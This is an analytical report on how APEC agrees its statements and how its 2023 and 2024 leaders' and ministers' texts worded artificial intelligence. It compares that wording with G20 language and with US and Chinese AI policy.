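# What APEC leaders and ministers said about artificial intelligence in 2023 and 2024

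## How APEC agrees its statements, and what they bind anyone to do

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum of 21 Pacific Rim members, including the United States, China, Japan and Russia, that works to lower barriers to trade and investment. Its leaders meet once a year and normally end their summit with a declaration they have all agreed to. They met in San Francisco in November 2023 and in Lima in November 2024, when many governments were settling their first positions on artificial intelligence (AI). The 2023 declaration does not mention AI, and the 2024 declaration has one sentence on it. Interpreting that sentence, or the lack of one in 2023, requires some knowledge of how APEC writes its declarations.

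### Twenty-one economies and no treaty

APEC's founding members in 1989 were Australia, Brunei Darussalam, Canada, Indonesia, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and the United States. China, Hong Kong and Chinese Taipei (the name under which Taiwan takes part) joined in 1991, Mexico and Papua New Guinea in 1993, Chile in 1994, and Peru, Russia and Viet Nam in 1998. APEC's *What is Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation?* says members are called "economies" because they deal with one another as economic entities. The term is also practical because Hong Kong and Chinese Taipei have their own seats, separate from China's.

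APEC members take on no treaty obligations, unlike members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Governments make their promises voluntarily and face no legal penalty if they don't act on them. APEC also has little central funding. According to its *How we work*, members contribute a total of $5 million a year, which funds the Secretariat in Singapore and projects. Any further money depends on what individual economies choose to give.

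APEC decides by consensus, and every member's view has equal weight. In practice, APEC issues a text once no member still objects to it, so Brunei can hold up a sentence as effectively as the United States can.

The best-known case of a blocked text comes from the 2018 summit in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea. Lawfare reported that China and the United States could not agree on a sentence in the draft declaration, "We agreed to fight protectionism including all unfair trade practices". An unnamed US official told reporters that China objected and the 20 other members endorsed the language, according to Gulf Times' *Apec meet fails to issue joint statement*. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, spoke more neutrally of differing visions on trade. The leaders went home without an agreed declaration for the first time, as DW reported in *APEC leaders fail to agree on joint statement* (2018).

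APEC's decisions bind nobody, yet it can lose a whole declaration over one clause. This is partly because agreed wording gets used again, and a government that has accepted a phrase once will find it harder to object the second time. The declaration sets APEC's priorities for the following year, and later texts refer back to it. In Lima in 2024, for instance, leaders repeated the importance of building inclusivity and sustainability into trade policy "as called for by Leaders last year".

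### From a working group to the leaders

APEC drafts its statements by host year, the calendar year in which one economy chairs the forum. The United States chaired in 2023, Peru in 2024, the Republic of Korea in 2025 and China in 2026. Leaders adopted their latest text in China on 19 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The host sets the year's theme and names the chair of the officials' meetings, which gives it considerable influence over what members discuss but no extra say over what they adopt.

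A sentence on a specialised subject often starts in a working group, where officials and technical experts from the 21 economies deal with a single field. The main body for digital matters is the Digital Economy Steering Group (DESG), which members agreed to set up in 2018 to oversee APEC's work on the internet and digital economy. Its job is to carry out the APEC Internet and Digital Economy Roadmap (AIDER), a 2017 framework with eleven focus areas, and it reports on this to the senior officials each year.

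Senior officials run APEC between summits. They meet several times a year, oversee the committees and working groups, and prepare recommendations for ministers and leaders. They also finish some texts themselves. In May 2024, after two weeks of working group sessions, the 21 economies approved two consensus statements at the second senior officials' meeting of Peru's year as host, as Andina reported in *APEC Peru 2024 second senior officials meeting concludes with two key declarations* (2024). One of them, the Arequipa Goals, concerned empowering people with disabilities.

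Anything meant for the leaders then goes to a concluding senior officials' meeting in the week of the summit. In 2025 that meeting ended on a Tuesday, its recommendations went to ministers on the Wednesday, and leaders were to finalise them on the Friday and Saturday, according to Eastern Mirror's *Senior APEC officials seek to reach common ground in trade*. That left three or four days between the officials' last session and the leaders' signature, so most of the wording presumably has to be settled beforehand. Every level works by consensus, so a phrase must be accepted at each one, and a member that dislikes it has several chances to have it removed.

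Businesses advise the leaders separately through the APEC Business Advisory Council (ABAC), which sends them recommendations in an annual report. No government has to agree to these recommendations, so they are not evidence of the 21 economies' views.

### Which text speaks for whom

The leaders' declaration ranks highest among APEC's statements. All 21 leaders agree to it, and it may have annexes on single subjects. The Golden Gate Declaration (2023) had one, a set of principles on inclusivity and sustainability in trade policy. The Machu Picchu Declaration (2024) had two: a statement on a possible free trade area of the Asia-Pacific, and the Lima Roadmap, a plan for bringing informal businesses and workers into the formal economy.

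Just before the summit, the foreign and trade ministers meet and issue a joint ministerial statement, also by consensus. *APEC Ministers Issue Joint Statement* (2023) records that the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and the trade representative, Katherine Tai, co-chaired the 2023 meeting. The statement's annex, on logistics services during a health emergency, is titled "Non-Binding Guidelines", even though nothing APEC agrees is binding.

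Ministers for single sectors such as energy, health or finance hold their own meetings through the year. Peru's year had 11 ministerial meetings among more than 280 meetings in total, according to Andina's *Member economies highlight 'historic' achievements and APEC Peru 2024's legacy* (2024). A consensus statement from energy ministers has the agreement of the economies represented at their meeting, but it remains a statement by energy ministers until leaders adopt its wording in their own. The leaders' declarations for 2023 and 2024 both list the year's sectoral meetings, and neither includes a meeting of digital ministers. The DESG's subject therefore had no ministerial statement of its own in those years, and its natural route upward was through the senior officials.

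Only the host is responsible for a chair's statement. When members failed to agree on a declaration in 2018, Papua New Guinea, as host, was to issue a chair's statement instead. In 2023 and 2024, the hosts issued chair's statements alongside the agreed texts to cover points the members could not agree to include.

### Where disagreement goes

In San Francisco the main such subject was Russia's war against Ukraine. The leaders' declaration does not mention it. President Joe Biden instead addressed it in a statement he issued as chair, as the archived copy of Biden's *Statement on the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation Economic Leaders Meeting* (2023) notes. APEC's version of that chair's statement (2023) has a long paragraph in which "most members strongly condemn the aggression against Ukraine", and a shorter one on an exchange of views about Gaza. It closes by explaining that some leaders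 had objected to including this language in the declaration because, in their view, APEC is not a forum for geopolitical issues. The foreign and trade ministers' chairs' statement (2023) gives the same reason in almost the same words.

The objectors had some support in the forum's own brochure, *APEC at a Glance*, which states that "APEC does not deal with geopolitical issues." But the 2022 leaders' declaration had included the "most members" wording, as Dawn noted in *APEC divided on wars in Gaza, Ukraine*. Consensus can cover a sentence that records a disagreement if every member will tolerate its inclusion. All of them did in 2022, but some would not in 2023.

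The leaders' chair's statement from Lima (2024) is three short paragraphs long. It says that some economies expressed views on Russia and Ukraine and on Gaza, and that some thought APEC could address these issues while others did not. The chair then urges everyone to strengthen a forum "based on consensus as its most important tool". The statement drops the earlier condemnation and no longer says what "most" economies thought, so a reader cannot tell which side was larger. Peru had already issued the same three paragraphs after the energy ministers' meeting in August (2024) and a high-level dialogue on mining in September (2024).

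These statements show that a chair has wide discretion over how much of a dispute to reveal. Neither of the chair's statements from the leaders' meetings mentions AI, so readers can't tell from them whether members argued over AI wording in those two years. If a phrase is missing from a declaration, a member may have blocked it, or nobody may have proposed it.

### What the verbs signal

The strength of a sentence in an agreed text depends mostly on its verb. In the Machu Picchu Declaration, leaders "note the importance of cooperation" on gender and climate, which shows that the subject came up but commits them to no action. On the informal economy, they "endorse the Lima Roadmap" and look forward to its implementation from 2025. Endorsing the roadmap, which runs to 2040, makes it the leaders' own, and officials can cite it when they ask for time or money.

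The weakest verb, “notes”, has an official meaning at the United Nations. The General Assembly's decision *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”*, adopted on 7 September 2001, defines both terms as expressing neither approval nor disapproval. The decision does not govern APEC, but many of the same foreign ministries write the texts in both places.

The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) provides a fuller scale, which sorts verbs by whether they can express a commitment. The program's scholars, at the University of Toronto, grade how far governments keep the promises they make at summits of the G7 (seven large advanced economies), the G20 (a wider group of major economies) and BRICS (a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China). They define a commitment as a precise, forward-looking promise that binds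 the members themselves, politically if not legally. For APEC, the scale is only an aid to reading the statements.

| Verb | Example from APEC leaders | How the Global Governance Program treats it |
|---|---|---|
| note | cooperation on gender and climate change (2024) | no commitment |
| recognize the importance | structural reform (2024) | no commitment |
| welcome | the San Francisco Principles on trade policy (2023) | no commitment |
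| encourage | economies to speed up work on the digital roadmap, AIDER (2023) | sometimes a commitment, and then a weak one |
| endorse | the Lima Roadmap (2024) | a commitment, but weak in the refined grading |
| commit | to carry out the Food Security Roadmap in full (2023) | a strong commitment |
| instruct | none in either declaration | can count if members will act on the instruction |

Leaders only welcomed the San Francisco Principles, the annex to the American declaration, but they endorsed the Lima Roadmap, an annex to the Peruvian one. Being attached to a declaration therefore does not settle how firmly leaders stand behind a document. The manual's basic list treats "endorse" as a commitment like any other, but a later refinement moves it down to the weak group. The refinement also moves down promises that leaders merely "reaffirm" or "reiterate", on the reasoning that repetition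 adds no new action.

Unlike the other verbs, "instruct" is addressed to people whom leaders and ministers control. A working group instructed to deliver a report by next year has to put it on the agenda, whereas a government can ignore a line that encourages economies to do something. Neither declaration uses the word. The closest is a 2024 line in which leaders "look forward to" their energy ministers defining a new goal for clean power.

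There is some evidence that governments comply more with commitments that use strong verbs. John Kirton and Jessica Rapson, whose 2020 study the manual summarises, graded the verbs in more than 200 G20 commitments and found that verb strength predicted compliance better than any other factor they tested. At the G7's 1996 summit in Lyon, compliance averaged 78 percent on the assessed commitments with strong verbs and 60 percent on those with weak ones. For the 2025 summit, the manual reports 78 percent for strong verbs, and its overall average of 75 percent implies about 70 percent for weak ones. It lists the weak verbs at 35 percent because a weighting step halves their score. Cause and effect may run the other way, since a government can easily accept a strong verb for something it already plans to do.

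Even a firmly worded APEC commitment can include a qualification that lets economies avoid it. In 2023 APEC's leaders committed to bridging the digital divide, including halving the gap between men and women by 2030. This is about as firm as APEC's wording gets, since it uses the verb "commit" and sets a number and a date. But the sentence ends "taking into account different domestic circumstances", and each economy judges its own circumstances.

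## The AI wording of the 2023 and 2024 statements

Three of the four main texts from 2023 and 2024 mention artificial intelligence, the exception being the leaders' Golden Gate Declaration. Foreign and trade ministers mentioned it in paragraph 12 of APEC's 2023 joint ministerial statement and at more length in paragraph 6 of APEC's *Joint Ministerial Statement* (2024). The strongest verb these texts use for AI is "encourage", which is a weak commitment at best on the Toronto scholars' scale.

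| Text | AI named? | Verbs | Benefits | Risks | Task given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers, 2023, para. 12 | yes, in passing | note | none | none | none |
| Leaders, 2023, para. 13 | no, only "digital technology" | explore, promote, welcome | "full potential" and "benefits" of digital technology | unspecified risks of digital technology | explore a joint policy response on digital technology |
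| Ministers, 2024, para. 6 | yes, in three sentences | commend, recognize, encourage | innovation, sustainable growth, changes to daily life | unspecified "challenges", as a topic for dialogue | keep exchanging views and contribute to international discussions "as appropriate" |
| Leaders, 2024, para. 11 | yes, in one sentence | recognize | innovation, sustainable growth, changes to daily life | none | none |

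### San Francisco, November 2023

The ministers' paragraph covers the whole digital economy in nine sentences. In the second, they commend APEC's Digital Month in Seattle and note initiatives to advance the digital economy, giving "stakeholder engagement and discussions on artificial intelligence" as an example of how the initiatives work. This is their only mention of AI. They do not record who took part in the discussions or what came of them, and they do not describe AI as promising or dangerous. The ministers are more specific about cloud computing in the same paragraph, where they cite the Recommendations for Cloud Transformation in APEC and predict that the document will speed up adoption.

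The leaders adopted their declaration two days after the ministers' meeting ended. In paragraph 13, they encourage all economies to speed up work on the digital roadmap, AIDER, in areas including data privacy, cloud computing and "emerging technologies". In the next sentence, which covers "digital technology" in general, they say they want to share its benefits and mitigate its risks, which they do not specify. They will also explore a policy response, and they welcome more international discussion of how to govern the technology.

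Both terms are broad enough to include AI, but also electronic invoicing, on which APEC's trade ministers had welcomed a set of principles that May. In the Golden Gate Declaration, the leaders mentioned risks and governance but did not name AI, although their ministers had named it in San Francisco that week, without mentioning any risk. A government that wanted to cite the declaration as a common position on AI would therefore have to argue that the leaders had AI in mind.

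### The New Delhi sentence

Two months earlier, G20 leaders had published a sentence that matches this one almost phrase by phrase, and theirs was about AI. It is in paragraph 61 of their New Delhi declaration of September 2023, under a heading about harnessing AI "Responsibly for Good and for All".

| Part of the sentence | New Delhi, September 2023 | San Francisco, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
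| Opening | "To unlock the full potential of AI" | "To unlock the full potential of digital technology" |
| Aims | "equitably share its benefits and mitigate risks" | "equitably share its benefits, and mitigate risks" |
| Joint action | "we will work together" | "we will explore a concerted and collaborative policy response" |
| Cooperation | "promote international cooperation" | "promote international cooperation on digital technology" |
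| Governance | "further discussions on international governance for AI" | "a continued international discussion on governance for digital technology" |

In both places where the G20 leaders wrote "AI", the APEC leaders wrote "digital technology", and they added the term a third time after "cooperation". The wording also changes at the end, where the G20 leaders wanted to discuss "international governance". In the APEC version, "international" describes the discussion, and it is unclear whether the governance would be international or domestic. A government that prefers to make its own rules could accept the APEC version more easily. The APEC leaders went further than the G20 on one point, because they offered to explore a policy response and the New Delhi sentence has no such offer.

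The rest of the G20 paragraph has no equivalent in the San Francisco statement. Just before the shared sentence, the G20 leaders list eleven matters that "must be addressed" if AI is to be responsible, including safety, bias, privacy and appropriate human oversight. Just after it, they reaffirm the G20's 2019 principles on AI and promise a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that also considers risks.

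The most likely explanation for the match is that APEC's drafters borrowed from the New Delhi declaration, although both sentences could come from a third text. The same APEC paragraph also promises to halve the digital gender gap by 2030, as does paragraph 65 of the New Delhi declaration.

The timing fits too. When APEC's trade ministers met in Detroit in May 2023, their paragraph on digital matters already contained much of what the leaders would use in November, including most of a long sentence on data flows and consumer trust. It contained nothing about unlocking potential or mitigating risks, so the leaders' sentence on those must have been added in the following six months. The New Delhi summit took place in the middle of that period.

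No public source shows who, if anyone, asked for "digital technology" in place of "AI". Nine APEC members also belong to the G20 and had accepted the sentence with "AI" in it: Australia, Canada, China, Indonesia, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Mexico, Russia and the United States. An objection could have come from one of the other twelve economies, or from a G20 member that was willing to discuss AI governance in New Delhi but did not want APEC to take it up. The drafters may instead have widened the term to suit a paragraph about a digital roadmap. It is unlikely that any member objected to all mention of AI, because ministers from the same 21 economies mentioned it that week.

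### Lima, November 2024

APEC's trade ministers agreed two sentences on AI in Arequipa on 18 May 2024, and the foreign and trade ministers repeated them word for word in Lima in November. In the first, the ministers call AI "an important tool" and credit it with "driving innovation, promoting sustainable economic growth, and transforming various aspects of daily life". In the second, they encourage economies to keep exchanging views and to contribute to international discussions of AI "as appropriate". Both texts contain the same typing error, a lowercase L instead of a capital I in the last "AI".

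Read literally, the second sentence oddly encourages economies to seek growth by continuing to exchange views about AI. The adjectives describing that growth, "innovative, inclusive, interconnected and sustainable", echo Peru's three priorities for its host year, so the drafters may have been fitting a new subject into the year's theme. The ministers do not say which international discussions they mean. "As appropriate" lets each economy decide which discussions matter to it and whether to join them, so it is hard to see how any member could fail to comply.

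In paragraph 6, the November ministers add that they commend the year's exchanges between economies and stakeholders on several issues, including "the benefits and challenges of Artificial Intelligence (AI)", and look forward to more. The word "challenges" is the closest any of the four texts comes to acknowledging that AI might do harm, but it only describes what people discussed at meetings. The ministers do not name any challenges or ask anyone to deal with them.

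The other addition encourages "responsible development and application of new technologies". It comes earlier in the paragraph, in a sentence that also covers digital connectivity, telecommunications infrastructure and the digital divide. AI is a new technology, and the ministers discuss it a few lines later, so it is reasonable to think they meant to include it. But they used the general term in the sentence about responsibility and named AI only in the sentences about growth and dialogue.

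Two days later the leaders cut this down further. In the sixth sentence of paragraph 11, they recognize "the potential of Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and list the same three effects that the trade ministers had listed in May. The ministers had said that AI "has become" an important tool, whereas the leaders refer only to its potential. The leaders also dropped the encouragement to exchange views, and they do not mention challenges or responsible development.

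The AI passage shrank from three sentences in the ministerial statement to one in the leaders' declaration, and neither text gives a reason. Leaders' declarations are usually shorter than ministerial statements, but space alone does not explain the cut, because the leaders kept other digital wording whole. For example, they repeated the ministers' sentence about data flows, privacy and trust in digital transactions unchanged.

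The Machu Picchu Declaration also has no equivalent of the 2023 San Francisco sentence on mitigating the risks of digital technology and discussing its governance. Paragraph 2 mentions minimizing risks, but it refers to rapid change in the world generally, and the areas it lists are trade and investment, the environment, food security and energy security. Between 2023 and 2024, the leaders began to name AI but stopped mentioning technological risk. Counting mentions of AI is a poor measure of progress here, because the 2023 declaration was more useful to a government seeking common rules.

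### "Safe, secure and trustworthy"

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" does not appear in either leaders' declaration or in either joint ministerial statement. The Biden administration, the G7 and a 2024 United Nations resolution all used it to describe the kind of AI they promoted.

Some words from the American phrase appear in the four texts, but not in passages specifically about AI. In all four, members undertake to strengthen trust in digital transactions, meaning online commerce. In 2024, ministers and leaders both call for a "safer and more inclusive digital ecosystem". The word "safer" was new for the leaders, whose 2023 version of the same list of adjectives did not mention safety. The 2024 ministers also stress "trust and security" in the use of information and communications technologies.

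### Trade, finance and small-business ministers

Of these three groups, only the trade ministers mentioned AI, and only in 2024. Their May 2023 text from Detroit covers digital technology, the roadmap and e-commerce, but not AI. APEC's small-business ministers met in Seattle in August 2023 and welcomed the Digital Month and smaller firms' uptake of digital tools, also without mentioning AI. Both 2023 texts were issued as chair's statements because China and Russia would not accept a paragraph on Ukraine. According to an opening note in each, every minister agreed to all the other paragraphs, which include the digital passages.

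APEC's finance ministers met in San Francisco on 13 November 2023, the day before the foreign and trade ministers. Their statement did not mention AI, but it included a paragraph on digital assets, a category that includes cryptocurrencies. In that paragraph, the ministers committed to efforts to maintain "high regulatory standards" and named risks to consumer protection, financial integrity and financial stability. A year later in Lima, APEC's finance ministers (2024) again did not mention AI. They wrote about open finance, the sharing of customers' financial data between providers, recognizing its potential and adding that it brings "new risks and challenges that must be addressed".

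These finance texts show that APEC's members can agree on wording that names a technology, identifies its dangers and calls for regulators to act. They did so for digital assets in the same week that the Golden Gate Declaration left AI unnamed, so APEC's usual drafting style does not fully explain why the AI wording is vague. Finance ministers did have an advantage, because their regulators already supervised the businesses concerned, while no group of APEC ministers had a comparable responsibility for AI.

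Other ministers in 2024 discussed practical uses of digital technology without naming AI. APEC's small-business ministers (2024), meeting in Pucallpa in September, wanted easy-to-use products to help small firms go digital. APEC's health ministers (2024) backed telehealth, and APEC's tourism ministers (2024) listed online booking platforms and payment systems. APEC's joint statement of women's and trade ministers (2024), issued in Arequipa on the same day as the trade ministers' two sentences on AI, covers digital skills and e-commerce but not AI. The trade ministers thus included AI in their general trade statement but did not yet mention it every time they discussed digital technology.

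### How an American business group read the Lima texts

Soon after the Lima summit, the National Center for APEC, a US business association, sent out a summary of the results. Its first key takeaway was that AI "gains prominence in APEC statements and 2025 priorities" (NCAPEC, 2024). The 2025 priorities are those of the Korean host year. The claim about the statements is correct in quantity. The two main texts contained one passing reference to AI between them in 2023 and four sentences about it in 2024, while the trade ministers' statements went from no sentences to two.

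The summary is less reliable on who agreed to what. NCAPEC reports that leaders recognized AI as "a key tool" for innovation and growth, but it was the ministers who called AI an "important tool", and the leaders had replaced that wording with "potential". NCAPEC also reports an emphasis on the responsible development and application of AI to ensure inclusive and sustainable growth. This combines two sentences from the ministers' paragraph. The sentence on responsible development is about "new technologies". The sentence on growth is about AI, but in it the ministers ask only for an exchange of views.

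Both changes are small, but they make the wording on AI look stronger than it was. Someone who relied on NCAPEC's summary would conclude that APEC had called for responsible AI and that its leaders had described AI as a key tool, and neither is in the agreed texts. A newsletter has to compress, and NCAPEC was summarizing the leaders' and ministers' texts together, which makes it easy to credit one group with the other's words.

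## What the United States and China each wanted said about AI

NCAPEC read the Lima texts as calling for responsible AI, which was close to what the US government was asking for elsewhere. By the end of October 2023, the US and Chinese governments had both published detailed positions on AI that covered risks and called for testing. Very little of this detail reached APEC's agreed texts, although the two governments had more of it in common than one might expect of rivals.

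### The American line

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eighteen days before APEC's leaders adopted the Golden Gate Declaration. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", sets out eight principles. The first, on safety and security, calls for standardized evaluations of AI systems and for ways to find and reduce their risks before they are used. It highlights dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and promises labels so that people can tell when AI made something. The other principles cover innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

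Under the order, the United States would work with "international allies and partners" to develop a framework for managing AI's risks. It would promote principles of AI safety and security more widely, with other nations "including our competitors". APEC includes both allies and competitors, so under the order it was a more natural place to promote principles than to write a framework.

Biden spoke about AI when he opened the final leaders' session in San Francisco on 17 November 2023. According to the White House transcript, he said leading AI companies had made voluntary commitments that summer to have their systems' security tested independently before release, watermark AI-generated content, and work to minimize risks such as bias and discrimination. He also said that, in the US, his executive order required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the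 government.

That aside matters because nearly everything specific in the speech was American domestic policy. Biden called AI a "shared challenge" and suggested that everyone there had a responsibility to seize its opportunities and manage its risks together. In the public part of the session, he did not ask the other leaders to adopt testing or watermarking, or to use the words "safe, secure and trustworthy". He spoke on the day they adopted the declaration, and officials had presumably settled its wording by then.

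The United States called its program for digital policy in APEC the Digital Pacific Agenda. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023) on the San Francisco summit describes the agenda's purpose as supporting the "responsible design, development, and deployment of emerging digital technologies" and securing digital access for consumers and businesses. The fact sheet does not mention AI. The host government used the same kind of general term in its own account of the year as the Golden Gate Declaration did, which makes it harder to argue that the United States pushed for a reference to AI and failed to get one.

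A year later, the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. 2024 APEC Outcomes* (2024) described the agenda in the same words and added "including artificial intelligence". The department listed two pieces of work involving AI. One was a series of policy dialogues on digital trade, partly about "measuring the impact of responsible artificial intelligence". The other, on technical standards, promoted uses of AI, blockchain and cloud computing in digitalization and in cooperation between regulators. The department did not list any work on testing AI models for safety, use the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", or claim the Lima declaration's sentence on AI as an American achievement.

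### The Chinese line

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had published the country's own position, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, earlier in October 2023. In it, the government argues that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". It wants developers to share AI under open-source terms and poorer countries to receive help and a larger say in making the rules. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The initiative does not name the United States, but it had been restricting China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022.

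The same document has much in common with Biden's order. China calls for a risk-based system of testing and assessment, and for AI that "always remains under human control". It says developers should build "trustworthy" technologies that others can review, monitor and trace. Like the Americans, the Chinese want protection against bias and misuse of personal data.

The United States and China differ most clearly over who should make the rules. China supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, and it wants decisions made by consensus, with respect for differences between countries' policies. The American order has no such proposal and puts allies first.

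Xi brought only part of this position to APEC. In his speech to the leaders, *Staying True to APEC Founding Mission And Enhancing Unity and Cooperation*, Xi (2023) named AI once, in a list of technologies whose use APEC should support as "new drivers of growth". He asked members to narrow the digital divide and work harder on the digital roadmap, AIDER. He also wanted an "open, fair, equitable and non-discriminatory environment" for scientific progress, and told the leaders to reject attempts to politicize trade or treat it as a security matter.

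A day earlier, Xi had said in a written speech to business executives, *Meeting Challenges with Unity of Purpose To Write a New Chapter* (2023), that Asia-Pacific development did not come from "erecting high fences around a small yard". This was a play on "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's description of its strict controls on a narrow range of advanced technologies.

In his Lima remarks, *Shouldering Responsibility to Our Times And Jointly Promoting Asia-Pacific Development*, Xi (2024) again called for cooperation on AI and urged the leaders to "tear down the walls" that impede trade, investment, technology and services. He also said China had proposed an initiative within APEC on "exchanges and dialogue on approaches to AI".

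In these three APEC speeches, Xi spoke about growth, access and barriers but did not mention any risk from AI. His government had written about testing and human control in October 2023. Biden did raise risk, so the two presidents sounded further apart at APEC than their governments' policies were.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments supported each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations in 2024. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, without a vote, on 21 March, according to the United Nations. The United States led the resolution, whose title begins "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". It covers development as well as safety, and in it the Assembly resolves to bridge AI and other digital divides. China was one of 123 co-sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution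 with US support on closing the gap*. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) called China's support a rare diplomatic victory for the United States at the UN.

China led the second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July. "Capacity-building" here means helping developing countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI. The Assembly encourages richer members to offer training, joint laboratories and transfers of technology "on mutually agreed terms". An early draft had 28 sponsors, of which only China and Indonesia were APEC members. By adoption the resolution had more than 140, including the United States, as Bloomberg (2024) reported in a story that called the non-binding text largely symbolic.

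The Chinese-led resolution uses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" four times, not counting a reference to the American resolution's title. Its sponsors also accepted softer wording than China had used in its 2023 initiative, which opposes "unilateral coercive measures". The resolution instead notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI's development. This may have been a compromise, since a government that considers its export controls lawful could accept the resolution's wording.

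The United States and China agreed on the resolution's wording but still disagreed about US restrictions on Chinese technology. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. ABC News reported that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, cited this line in criticizing the United States on the day the Assembly adopted the resolution. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu said such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment and asked Washington to lift them.

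All of APEC's 21 economies except Hong Kong and Chinese Taipei are UN members, and none of those 19 called for a vote on either resolution. So by the Lima summit, the United States, China and Russia had all allowed the UN to adopt the wording "safe, secure and trustworthy". APEC's drafters could have copied it, as they seem to have copied from the G20 the year before.

### What Biden and Xi agreed between themselves

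Biden and Xi also reached bilateral understandings on AI in both summit weeks. The other 19 economies took no part in them, and neither leaders' declaration mentions them, but they are easy to mistake for APEC results because of where and when the two presidents met.

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, south of San Francisco. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve safety through talks between their governments. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the same agreement without mentioning risk or safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a research institute, judged the agreement modest because neither side had explained what form the talks would take or what they would cover. It also found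 the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

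The two presidents also affirmed the need to address AI's risks and improve its safety, and cited their support for each other's UN resolutions. According to the American readout, they agreed on the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China had used the same phrase in its 2023 initiative, which asked major countries for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

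On the same day that Biden and Xi endorsed a text about AI's risks, they and APEC's other leaders adopted the Machu Picchu Declaration, which mentions only AI's potential.

### How much of each line reached the joint texts

The table compares each government's main points with the four APEC texts.

| Point | United States | China | APEC's joint texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and innovation | yes | yes | yes; credited to AI by name in 2024 |
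| Digital divides and inclusion | yes | yes | yes, for digital technology generally |
| Responsible development | Digital Pacific Agenda | 2023 initiative | ministers in 2024, for "new technologies" |
| Exchanging views on AI | Biden's call for shared solutions | China's APEC initiative on dialogue | ministers in 2024 |
| Safety testing | executive order; Biden's remarks | 2023 initiative, but not Xi's APEC speeches | no |
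| Opposition to technology barriers | no | 2023 initiative; Xi's speeches | not in connection with AI |
| A framework or institution for governing AI | a framework with allies and partners | an institution discussed at the UN | no |

In the 2024 ministerial statement, the phrase "responsible development and application of new technologies" resembles the American description of the Digital Pacific Agenda, and the ministers' encouragement to keep exchanging views on AI resembles China's initiative on exchanges and dialogue. Either government may have supplied wording, but both phrases are common in diplomacy, and no published draft shows where they came from.

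Disagreement over access to technology may explain what the ministers and leaders left out. Xi wanted the barriers removed, while Biden told him in both years that the United States would keep acting to stop others using advanced American technologies against its security. A sentence on who should have access to AI would have reopened that argument, unlike one on growth or dialogue. It is less plausible that China refused to discuss AI's dangers, because in 2024 it co-sponsored the American resolution, put "safe, secure and trustworthy" into its own, and affirmed in Lima the need to address AI's risks. This is an inference from the two governments' public positions, since neither has described the negotiations.

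APEC's economic remit explains some of the gaps. *FACT SHEET* (2023), from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), calls APEC an "economic forum", and a statement on nuclear weapons would clearly have been out of place there. The remit doesn't explain the gap on safety testing, because APEC officials regularly work on product standards and regulation, and the State Department's list includes standards work involving AI. The finance ministers had also named the risks of digital assets, and no one decided that the subject was outside APEC's business.

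The hosts' priorities may have mattered too. After speaking about AI in San Francisco, Biden immediately handed over to Peru's president, Dina Boluarte, who spoke about women, young people and the environment but did not mention AI. Peru's theme for 2024 was "Empower. Include. Grow.", which fit wording on AI and sustainable growth better than wording on testing.

This explanation works less well for 2023, when the host was the United States, the government with the most to say about AI safety. Its executive order came very late in its host year, but the companies' commitments dated from the summer and the G20 sentence from September, so it already had material it could have used.

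The most likely explanation is that neither government put much effort into getting AI safety into an APEC text. The United States could work on a framework with its allies, China preferred the UN, and the two could discuss military dangers directly. The American fact sheets and Xi's speeches are consistent with this, since neither show a government asking APEC for safety commitments. But this evidence is indirect, because governments rarely publicize proposals that other members turned down.

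### How both positions moved after Lima

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). In another order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, he told officials to immediately review all policies and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" thus lost its main basis in American policy, though the UN resolutions that use it still stand.

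The United States has nonetheless continued to join APEC's consensus on AI. Leaders agreed on an APEC AI Initiative at the 2025 summit in Gyeongju, Republic of Korea, according to *APEC summit adopts declarations on AI and demographic change* (Hairsine, 2025). American consent is only weak evidence of what the Trump administration wanted APEC to do.

China became more ambitious over the same period. At the Gyeongju summit, Xi (2025) said in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* that AI was "opening new horizons for humanity" while the gap in global development widened. He proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to develop rules for AI and deepen cooperation. He also wanted countries to treat AI as a "public good for the international community", according to TechInformed, a technology news site.

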